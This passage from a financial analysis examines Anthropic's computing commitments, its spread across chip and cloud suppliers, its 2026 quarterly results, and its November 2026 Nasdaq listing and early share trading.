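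They also have to divide the model, which is too big for one chip, differently for each system. Amazon links 64 Trainium2 chips in a unit with about 6 terabytes of memory, while Google can join 9,216 TPUs in a pod, according to Converge Digest's *What We Know About Anthropic’s Infrastructure Commitments So Far*. Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack has 72 GPUs. A division that keeps every chip busy on one system can leave many chips on another waiting for data. Engineers then have to check that Claude's answers are equally good on every system, since chips round numbers slightly differently and the errors can build up.

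The software that assigns each job to a chip took "years of significant investment to build", according to the prospectus, as quoted by Forlini. In April, Anthropic (2026) said it uses several kinds of chip so that each job can run on the one that suits it best and customers get a more reliable service.

Anthropic can move the work of serving customers between suppliers more easily than it can move training. It runs many separate copies of Claude, each on a small group of chips, so when GPUs are short it can start copies on TPUs and send requests there. A large training run needs thousands of chips on one fast network for weeks or months. Moving it halfway through would mean dividing the model across the new chips and checking that training still behaved as before. Amazon remains Anthropic's main training provider, so a long failure at Amazon would be especially disruptive.

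Anthropic has not disclosed what this flexibility costs. If each chip family needed 200 specialist engineers at $1 million a year each, four families would cost $800 million a year, about 2% of Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending on computing and infrastructure. Badly tuned software could waste more than that. If Claude ran 20% less efficiently on 1,000 MW of AMD GPUs than on a chip Anthropic knew well, the loss would be about $2.2 billion a year, at $11 million per MW a year. Large inefficiencies do occur. Before Anthropic rented Colossus 1, SpaceX's AI business was getting only about 11% of the GPUs' theoretical output, according to Converge Digest.

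Anthropic can justify this work because a small saving on its bill of nearly $40 billion a year pays for a lot of engineers. A buyer of a few hundred megawatts could hardly justify it.

### What Anthropic gains from many suppliers

Speed is the best-supported benefit of spreading suppliers. Epoch AI argues that several developers can prepare sites at the same time, each using land, permits and power connections that it already controls. Smaller companies have found sites such as old aluminium smelters and failed hydrogen projects that still have large grid connections, according to Parekh. Anthropic needs the speed partly because it has misjudged demand. According to Global Data Center Hub, it buys computing 12 to 18 months ahead and has told investors that it underestimated its needs in the past.

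Investors and analysts cited by Parekh estimate that opening the Louisiana site one month early would bring in at least $1.3 billion of revenue, compared with $200 million for chips. That assumes the whole site serves paying customers. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was roughly $27 million per MW a year across all its computing, including research. At that rate, the Louisiana site would bring in about $550 million a month, still well over twice the cost of the chips. While demand lasts, Anthropic should therefore accept a somewhat worse price from a supplier that can deliver earlier.

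The evidence that spreading suppliers strengthens Anthropic's bargaining position is mixed. AMD's promised investment and Akamai's warrant look like discounts for a customer that could have gone elsewhere. But Anthropic had no alternative when it accepted SpaceX's price. A threat to switch works only if another supplier has machines to offer. Anthropic can use the option of buying AMD's chips to bargain over new orders, but not to renegotiate the $276.2 billion of cloud minimums it has already promised. Its bargaining position should improve if supply catches up with demand.

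Having several suppliers limits the damage if a small one fails. Losing SpaceX in April 2027 would be more serious, since it provides nearly a quarter of the capacity Anthropic runs now. When SpaceX's monthly fee was $1.25 billion, PitchBook estimated that an emergency move off its machines would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, including replacement capacity and the work of reorganising Anthropic's systems. If that cost has risen in line with the fee, it would now be about $7 billion to $12 billion.

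Anthropic would probably have no idle machines to move the work to, but it could take machines away from research. Research and training seem to use most of its computing, so it could probably keep serving customers after losing a quarter of its capacity, though this would delay its next models.

### Delays that come together

Anthropic's suppliers rely on many of the same companies further up the supply chain, but some accounts describe Anthropic as more independent than that. Converge Digest wrote that it had freed its work from dependence on "any single supply-chain or interconnect bottleneck". Park wrote that no single landlord, cloud provider or chip vendor controls its capacity, which may be true of any one of its direct suppliers.

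SpaceX, Microsoft, CoreWeave, Nscale, Lambda and Volta all run Nvidia GPUs for Anthropic. Even the four chip families share factories, because Taiwan's TSMC makes the main chips for all of them and three companies make most of the fast memory beside those chips. The Information has reported that Anthropic was discussing a custom chip with Samsung, which could eventually give it a second manufacturer. Grid connections are also scarce for everyone, and an analyst quoted by CIO Dive described AI as moving "from a chip race to a systems-and-power race". Most of the smaller suppliers also need the same lenders.

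Suppose Anthropic expects 2,500 MW in one year and each supplier has a 20% chance of being late. It could order everything from one company, or 500 MW from each of five. If their delays are independent, the chance that all five are late is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a problem that delays all five suppliers, such as a memory shortage. Each supplier's overall risk stays at 20% if it has an 11% chance of being late for its own reasons when there is no shared problem.

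| | One supplier | Five independent suppliers | Five with a shared risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average capacity delayed | 500 MW | 500 MW | 500 MW |
| Chance that nothing is late | 80% | 33% | 50% |
| Chance that at least 1,500 MW is late | 20% | 6% | 11% |
| Chance that everything is late | 20% | 0.03% | 10% |

Spreading the order reduces the chance of a disaster, but it makes at least some delay more likely and leaves the average delay unchanged. The chance of a disaster falls almost to zero if the suppliers are independent, but only by half with the shared risk. Real risks probably lie between the last two columns, because a shortage would rarely delay every supplier by the same amount.

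A fifth neocloud waiting for the same Nvidia racks therefore adds little protection, although it may bring capacity sooner. Using a different kind of chip protects Anthropic better. Machines already running protect it best, because they are past the stages where financing, construction and chip supply can go wrong.

By that standard Anthropic is less diversified than its list of suppliers suggests. Amazon's machines and Google's TPUs provide about three quarters of the capacity it runs now, and New Carlisle provides about 30%. TPUs also make up about 2,100 MW of the 2,600 MW firmly due in 2027. If Broadcom or TSMC had trouble with the next TPU, Anthropic would lose far more capacity that year than if Nscale, Lambda and Volta all failed. Those three together would supply only about 940 MW even if they delivered in full.

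## What the spending meant for the listing

Anthropic priced its shares about two weeks after disclosing that it had promised to pay roughly $900 billion, mostly for computing. Buyers had to judge whether its revenue would grow fast enough to cover the payments. The third-quarter results, which Anthropic filed the same day it disclosed the total, were mixed.

### Revenue against computing costs

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
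| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $4.73 billion | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | About $3.4 billion | $5.56 billion | $9.86 billion |
| Computing per dollar of revenue | About 71 cents | 48 cents | 58 cents |
| Operating result | Loss of $1.67 billion | Profit of $974 million | Loss of $567 million |

The figures for the later two quarters come from the November amendment, as Rijo and Cape Fear Advisors reported it. The first quarter's revenue and loss are the half-year figures minus the second quarter's, and the 71 cents is PitchBook's figure. Some press accounts from October give different numbers for the third quarter because they came out before the filing. For example, Mowshowitz used revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, while the filing has $16.96 billion and 15%.

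Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose 47% and computing costs rose 77%. If computing had stayed at 48 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would have spent $1.7 billion less and made an operating profit. It would also have made a profit without the $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. That charge was non-cash, so the headline loss makes the quarter look worse than it was.

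Most of that rise came from the $5.0 billion of expensive short-term capacity. If Anthropic had paid half as much for it, computing would have cost about 43 cents per dollar, less than in the second quarter. This suggests Anthropic was still getting more revenue from each machine. But it had ordered too few machines on long contracts, so it ran short, and it could run short again.

Revenue growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Cape Fear Advisors found that the third quarter was the first on record to add fewer dollars than the one before, $5.4 billion against $6.8 billion. Growth of 47% in three months would be extraordinary for almost any other company, but Anthropic had signed contracts that assumed a lot more growth to come.

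Headlines also reported a much larger loss. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion was a non-cash change in fair value. Anthropic had borrowed from investors with notes that convert into shares. The notes rose in value with the shares, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss for the company. Anthropic did not pay out the $72.4 billion, so the net loss is almost no help in judging whether it can afford its computing.

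### Customers who can leave

Because many of its customers can leave at short notice, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of June, according to Kahn. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic earns that much in less than two months. The contracted revenue is about 15% of the $70.7 billion Anthropic owes its suppliers in the year to September 2027.

Anthropic told investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. It also told them to expect its growth rate to decline.

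Customers have been free to leave all along and have mostly bought more, which is the best argument against worrying. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% in September, which means customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. Rijo found in the filing that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 of them more than $10 million, so losing any one of them would hardly matter.

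They might leave together, though, if a competitor released a much better model, and the third quarter gives some evidence of this. Mowshowitz linked the slowdown to a period when users disliked several new versions of Claude and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He also mentioned claims that customers use less in the summer, and expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. If he was right about the cause, a few months of weaker models cost Anthropic billions of dollars in revenue, while its payments to Google and Amazon stayed the same.

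A price war would hurt in a similar way. If Anthropic had charged 20% less per token in the third quarter and customers had used the same amount, computing would have cost 73 cents per dollar of revenue. Lower prices usually bring more use, but Anthropic had no spare machines to serve it.

Anthropic may also have to turn away some revenue. It estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months came from customers who had violated its usage policy, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

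### Testing Amodei's low-growth plan

Amodei's claim that Anthropic plans around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile, has some consequences that outsiders can check.

A company that plans for low growth should usually run short of capacity, as Anthropic did in 2026. Its $5.0 billion of short-term computing in a single quarter is decent evidence that its earlier orders were cautious. But this is only one year, and demand for Claude that year would have surprised almost anyone.

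Anthropic's commitments seem to have grown in line with its revenue. At the end of 2025, it had about $105 billion of purchase commitments and leases that had not started. Its revenue in the last quarter of that year was about $2.1 billion, judging from the published figures for the full year and the first three quarters. By November 2026, the commitments were $900.9 billion and quarterly revenue was $17.0 billion. Commitments were about 50 times quarterly revenue on both dates, although the two commitment totals may not count exactly the same things.

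A ratio that was cautious at $2.1 billion a quarter may not be cautious at $17.0 billion, because growth generally gets harder as a company gets larger.

A harsher test is to suppose that Anthropic stops growing altogether. Assume that its revenue stays at the third quarter's level until the end of 2030, that it pays everything due by then, and that its other costs stay at $5.7 billion a quarter, leaving out the donation charge:

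- Revenue over 4.25 years: $288 billion
- Computing and related commitments: $452 billion
- Other costs: $96 billion
- Shortfall: $260 billion

Anthropic had about $131 billion when it filed its prospectus and received about $118 billion more, before fees, when it listed. The total of $249 billion would last until about November 2030. Without the money from the listing, Anthropic would have run out in the spring of 2029. If revenue immediately fell by half and Anthropic cut none of its other costs, the $249 billion would run out by the middle of 2029.

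These dates are rough because the payments will probably bunch in the middle of the period, some of the conditional contracts would lapse in a slump, and part of Anthropic's cash is in a restricted account for Broadcom. But the test suggests that Anthropic could survive several years of no growth, a worse outcome than most people would put at the 10th percentile. This supports Amodei's claim to have kept a margin of safety, with the large qualification that shareholders supplied nearly half of it in November 2026.

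### How much revenue the commitments need

Surviving is a low bar for a company that investors valued at $1.5 trillion. They would want to know how much revenue Anthropic needs for its computing to cost no more, relative to sales, than it does now. EconoTimes reported that $451.6 billion falls due between October 2026 and the end of 2030, which gives a simple estimate:

- $451.6 billion ÷ 4.25 years ≈ $106 billion a year
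- $106 billion ÷ $0.58 ≈ $183 billion of revenue a year
- Revenue at the third quarter's pace: about $68 billion a year

Anthropic's revenue would therefore have to average about 2.7 times its present level.

Anthropic would need $221 billion in revenue to match the second quarter's ratio of 48 cents per dollar of revenue. The $183 billion would be enough to repeat the third quarter, when it roughly broke even, but the second quarter was more profitable. Because the payments are fixed, they become a smaller share of revenue only if revenue grows.

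Removing the conditional deals lowers both figures, but Anthropic has not disclosed how much of their $213.8 billion falls due before 2031. About a quarter of everything due after September 2027 is conditional. If the same share applies up to the end of 2030, roughly $101 billion would drop out. The last row of the table is a lower limit because it removes the full $213.8 billion, as if all of it fell due by the end of 2030, when six-year contracts such as Nscale's run well past that date.

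| Commitments counted | Average payment a year | Revenue needed at 58 cents | Revenue needed at 48 cents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of them | $106 billion | $183 billion | $221 billion |
| Without a proportionate share of the conditional deals | $83 billion | $142 billion | $172 billion |
| Without any of the $213.8 billion | $56 billion | $96 billion | $117 billion |

Even the lowest figure is about 40% above the third quarter's pace.

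The growth this requires is less daunting than the multiples make it look. If revenue rose by a little over 10% every quarter, reaching about $310 billion in 2030, Anthropic would take in enough by the end of that year to pay all the commitments with an average of 58 cents of each dollar of revenue. That quarterly rate is far below the 47% it managed in its disappointing third quarter, but it amounts to growing by almost half each year, and very few companies have done that for four years from such a size.

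The first year matters most, because Anthropic can avoid very little of what it owes by September 2027. Cape Fear Advisors worked out two paths for revenue over those four quarters. One repeats the third quarter's growth rate. The other has growth slowing as sharply as it did in the third quarter, so that each quarter's rate is about a third of the one before. Dividing the $70.7 billion by each path's revenue gives the cost of the commitments per dollar:

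| Growth over the four quarters to September 2027 | Revenue | Commitments per dollar of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $67.8 billion | $1.04 |
| Slowing as sharply as in the third quarter | $81.7 billion | 87 cents |
| 25% a quarter | $122 billion | 58 cents |
| 47% a quarter | $193.6 billion | 37 cents |

Growth of about 25% a quarter would keep the ratio steady. Anthropic's payments that year would be nearly the same however fast sales grow, so it could be very profitable or lose tens of billions of dollars depending on that growth.

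The method has several weaknesses, most of which make Anthropic's position look better than it is. The commitments are minimums, and Anthropic will certainly buy more computing than it has ordered. They probably also leave out any payments to SpaceX, which could be $37 billion a year, after the first dates on which Anthropic could have ended those agreements.

Revenue also overstates what Anthropic has available to pay for machines. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic, First Read* that Anthropic records sales through cloud marketplaces gross, counting everything the customer pays as revenue and the cloud company's fee as a cost. These sales made up 48% of revenue in the first half. If the fee were 20%, an illustrative figure, the third quarter's net revenue would be about $15.3 billion and computing would take 64 cents of each dollar.

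The comparison also mixes cash payments (the commitments) with an accounting expense (the 58 cents). A company can pay for a machine well before or after it records the expense. Some of the commitments are for power and rent, which may appear under different headings.

The 58 cents includes a lot of short-term capacity at high prices, and newer machines on long contracts should provide more computing per dollar. Anthropic could then earn more revenue from the same payments, if customers want the extra tokens and competitors don't force it to pass on the whole saving.

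### The offering

Anthropic gave its first price range on 10 November, in the same amendment that raised the commitments to $900.9 billion. It planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised at most $64.35 billion. Eight days later it sold 980 million shares at $83, raising $81.3 billion. Demand was strong enough for Anthropic to sell 19% more shares than planned at a price above the range.

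Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's initial public offering was the largest ever by initial proceeds, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. The price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in its last private funding round in May.

The widely reported $81.3 billion is neither the full size of the sale nor the amount Anthropic received. Anthropic (2026) gave the final numbers on 20 November:

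| | Shares | Value at $83 | Who received the money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New shares in the initial sale | 956 million | $79.4 billion | Anthropic |
| Existing holders' shares | 24 million | $2.0 billion | Those holders |
| Underwriters' option | 147 million | $12.2 billion | Anthropic |
| Private placement | 313 million | $26.0 billion | Anthropic |
| Total | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion | $117.6 billion to Anthropic |

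The underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, had an option to buy 15% more shares at the offer price, and they used all of it. That brought the public sale to $93.5 billion, which is also more than SpaceX's final $85.7 billion. The timing was lucky for Anthropic, because banks normally use such an option only while the shares trade above the offer price, and these were trading below it within days.

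The $26.0 billion placement was a separate sale at the same price, and the $81.3 billion does not include it. The buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC. They received non-voting shares.

All seven companies, including the memory maker Micron, make money from Anthropic's computing, and they provided 22% of the money that Anthropic raised. This adds to the evidence for the circular-money criticism, though most of the total came from investors who sell Anthropic nothing. The public sale is a better test than the $26.0 billion of what independent buyers thought of the commitments, because a supplier might accept a high share price if its investment helps a customer pay for more chips.

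The $117.6 billion Anthropic raised is about 1.7 times the $70.7 billion due in the first year. The public sale alone would cover that year with about $21 billion left over. Payments then rise to an average of $117 billion a year, so the full amount raised would pay for only one of those later years. It covers about a quarter of what is due by the end of 2030 and 13% of the $900.9 billion total.

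Share sales on this scale can cover the shortfall for a year or two while revenue catches up, but customers have to pay for the rest. The commitments are still the obvious reason for a company that already had $131 billion to raise so much more. The cash lets Anthropic sign contracts with less help from guarantors such as Google and Broadcom, and may persuade lenders to finance suppliers that depend on its promises to pay.

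### Trading since 19 November

| Date | Price |
| --- | --- |
| 18 November | $83.00 offer price |
| 19 November | Opened at $111.50, closed at $97.17 |
| 24 November | Fell to $75.61, closed at $81.91 |
| Lowest point that week | $73.85 |
| 30 November | Closed at $106.45 |
| 3 December | Reached $123.18 |

Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the offer price (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They closed at $97.17 (Inquisitr, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026), 17% above the offer price. The main American share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day on worries about AI (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), so this was a good result.

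On 24 November, the fourth day of trading, the shares closed below $83 for the first time. *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company's market value briefly dipped below $1 trillion. The $1.5 trillion value at $83 a share uses a larger share count. It is "fully diluted", so it includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later, about 18 billion in all. The $1 trillion figure implies about 13 billion shares, presumably those that already exist.

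The shares recovered even faster, rising 16% on 30 November alone, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 3 December they reached a new high, nearly 50% above the offer price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

### Optimists and sceptics

The first Wall Street ratings were favourable. Needham, a brokerage, set a price target of $150, and five firms that recommended buying had an average target of about $116, according to *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026). Canaccord followed with $135. None of the named firms helped sell the shares, which makes their views a little more independent. Analysts at the underwriting banks usually wait about 25 days before publishing. Jay Goldberg of Seaport, who had earlier commented on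 Broadcom's loans to Anthropic, began coverage without a rating or a target.

It is hard to tell from a price target alone what an analyst thinks of the computing contracts. PitchBook gave more detailed reasoning for both sides in June, before the prospectus was public. It treated the SpaceX contract partly as an advantage, because a known monthly cost is easier to plan around than changing market prices. That argument looks weaker now, since the fee has been rising steeply and either party can end the agreements in 2027. It applies better to the long TPU leases, which fix Anthropic's rent for five years.

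PitchBook's strongest argument for optimism was that Anthropic's computing costs were falling relative to revenue. It expected Anthropic to spend 56 cents on computing per dollar of revenue in the second quarter, and Anthropic spent 48. PitchBook then called the third quarter the real test, because SpaceX's introductory discount would have ended. The result was mixed. Computing costs rose to 58 cents per dollar, but the margin, which PitchBook calculates by subtracting all computing costs from revenue, was 42%, still within the 40% to 50% range it thought a $965 billion valuation required.

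PitchBook calculated that Anthropic would be worth only $180 billion to $290 billion if that margin settled below 35%, meaning that computing cost more than 65 cents per dollar of revenue. The commitments due by September 2027 would alone exceed that level if revenue over the year were below about $109 billion. Revenue could therefore grow by nearly 60% from the third quarter's pace and the margin could still be below 35%.

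PitchBook's other sceptical argument was that Anthropic had used up $126.8 billion of investors' money without producing spare cash. The prospectus largely refuted this by showing that Anthropic still had most of the money it had raised. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic will need even more computing power than it has ordered. On this view, the commitments are a sign of demand, and the danger is having too few machines, as Anthropic did in the summer of 2026.

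But a strong first half of 2026 is weak evidence about contracts that mostly begin in 2027 and 2028. Even if Anthropic has wasted no money so far, the sceptics would be right if growth slowed before the new machines were fully used.

Anthropic needed more revenue to justify its share price than to pay for its contracts. PitchBook estimated that a value of $965 billion assumed revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. At the same ratio, a value of $1.5 trillion assumes roughly $540 billion to $700 billion. Anthropic could comfortably pay for its commitments with about $310 billion, which steady growth of 10% a quarter would bring. Shareholders who bought at $83 could therefore lose a lot of money even if Anthropic never missed a payment to a supplier.

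### What moves the share price

Investors had more than two weeks to read about the $895.4 billion in commitments before they bought, and they paid more than Anthropic had first asked, so the size evidently did not deter them. It is impossible to tell whether the commitments lowered the price, because nobody knows what investors would have paid for the same company with smaller contracts. Smaller contracts would also have meant less capacity and slower growth.

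Later price movements are even harder to connect with the contracts. Anthropic's fully diluted value rose by about $890 billion in less than two weeks, as the share price went from its low of $73.85 to its high of $123.18. That increase was nearly as large as all its commitments, and it would be very hard to explain by anything investors had learned about payments that stretch to 2045.

Other causes of the stock's moves are easier to find. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) noted that investors widely see the stock as a proxy for AI companies in general. *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026) reported that CoreWeave and Nebius fell 8% on the day Anthropic's stock dropped below $83. Employees could sell a tenth of their shares from the first day, which added to the supply. The German article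 *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) reported that by early December traders expected the stock to join the Nasdaq 100. Funds that track the index would then have to buy it.

Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, quoted an analyst who called the November fall "the real price discovery", meaning the market had begun to find the shares' true value. The shares were at a record high nine days later. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) was more careful, reporting that the cause was not immediately clear.

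The commitments probably make the shares more volatile. If Anthropic had revenue of $183 billion, fixed computing payments of $106 billion, and other costs equal to a third of revenue, as in the third quarter, its profit would be $16 billion. If revenue were 10% lower and the other costs fell with it, profit would be only about $4 billion. Because so much of its spending is fixed, a modest change in expected growth has a large effect on expected profit, and investors changed their minds about AI companies' growth several times that autumn.

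A high share price also doesn't mean that suppliers and lenders are safe. Shareholders' potential gains are unlimited, so they may pay a lot for a company with a real chance of failing. A lender gets back at most its loan plus interest, so it cares mainly about the chance of failure. The interest rate on debt that no other company guarantees is therefore better evidence of whether Anthropic can keep its promises. The 8.5% rate on the junior debt in the first Broadcom vehicle was well above what a very safe borrower pays, although those lenders would also be repaid only after the senior ones.

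The share price affects how easily Anthropic could raise more money. To cover a year's commitments of $70.7 billion at $120 a share, it would have to sell about 590 million new shares, or 3% of its fully diluted total. At $73.85, it would have to sell about 960 million, or 5%. A company that wants to keep growing could accept either, if the market could absorb so many shares without the price falling. But Anthropic would be most likely to need the money after its growth had disappointed investors, when the price would probably be far lower.
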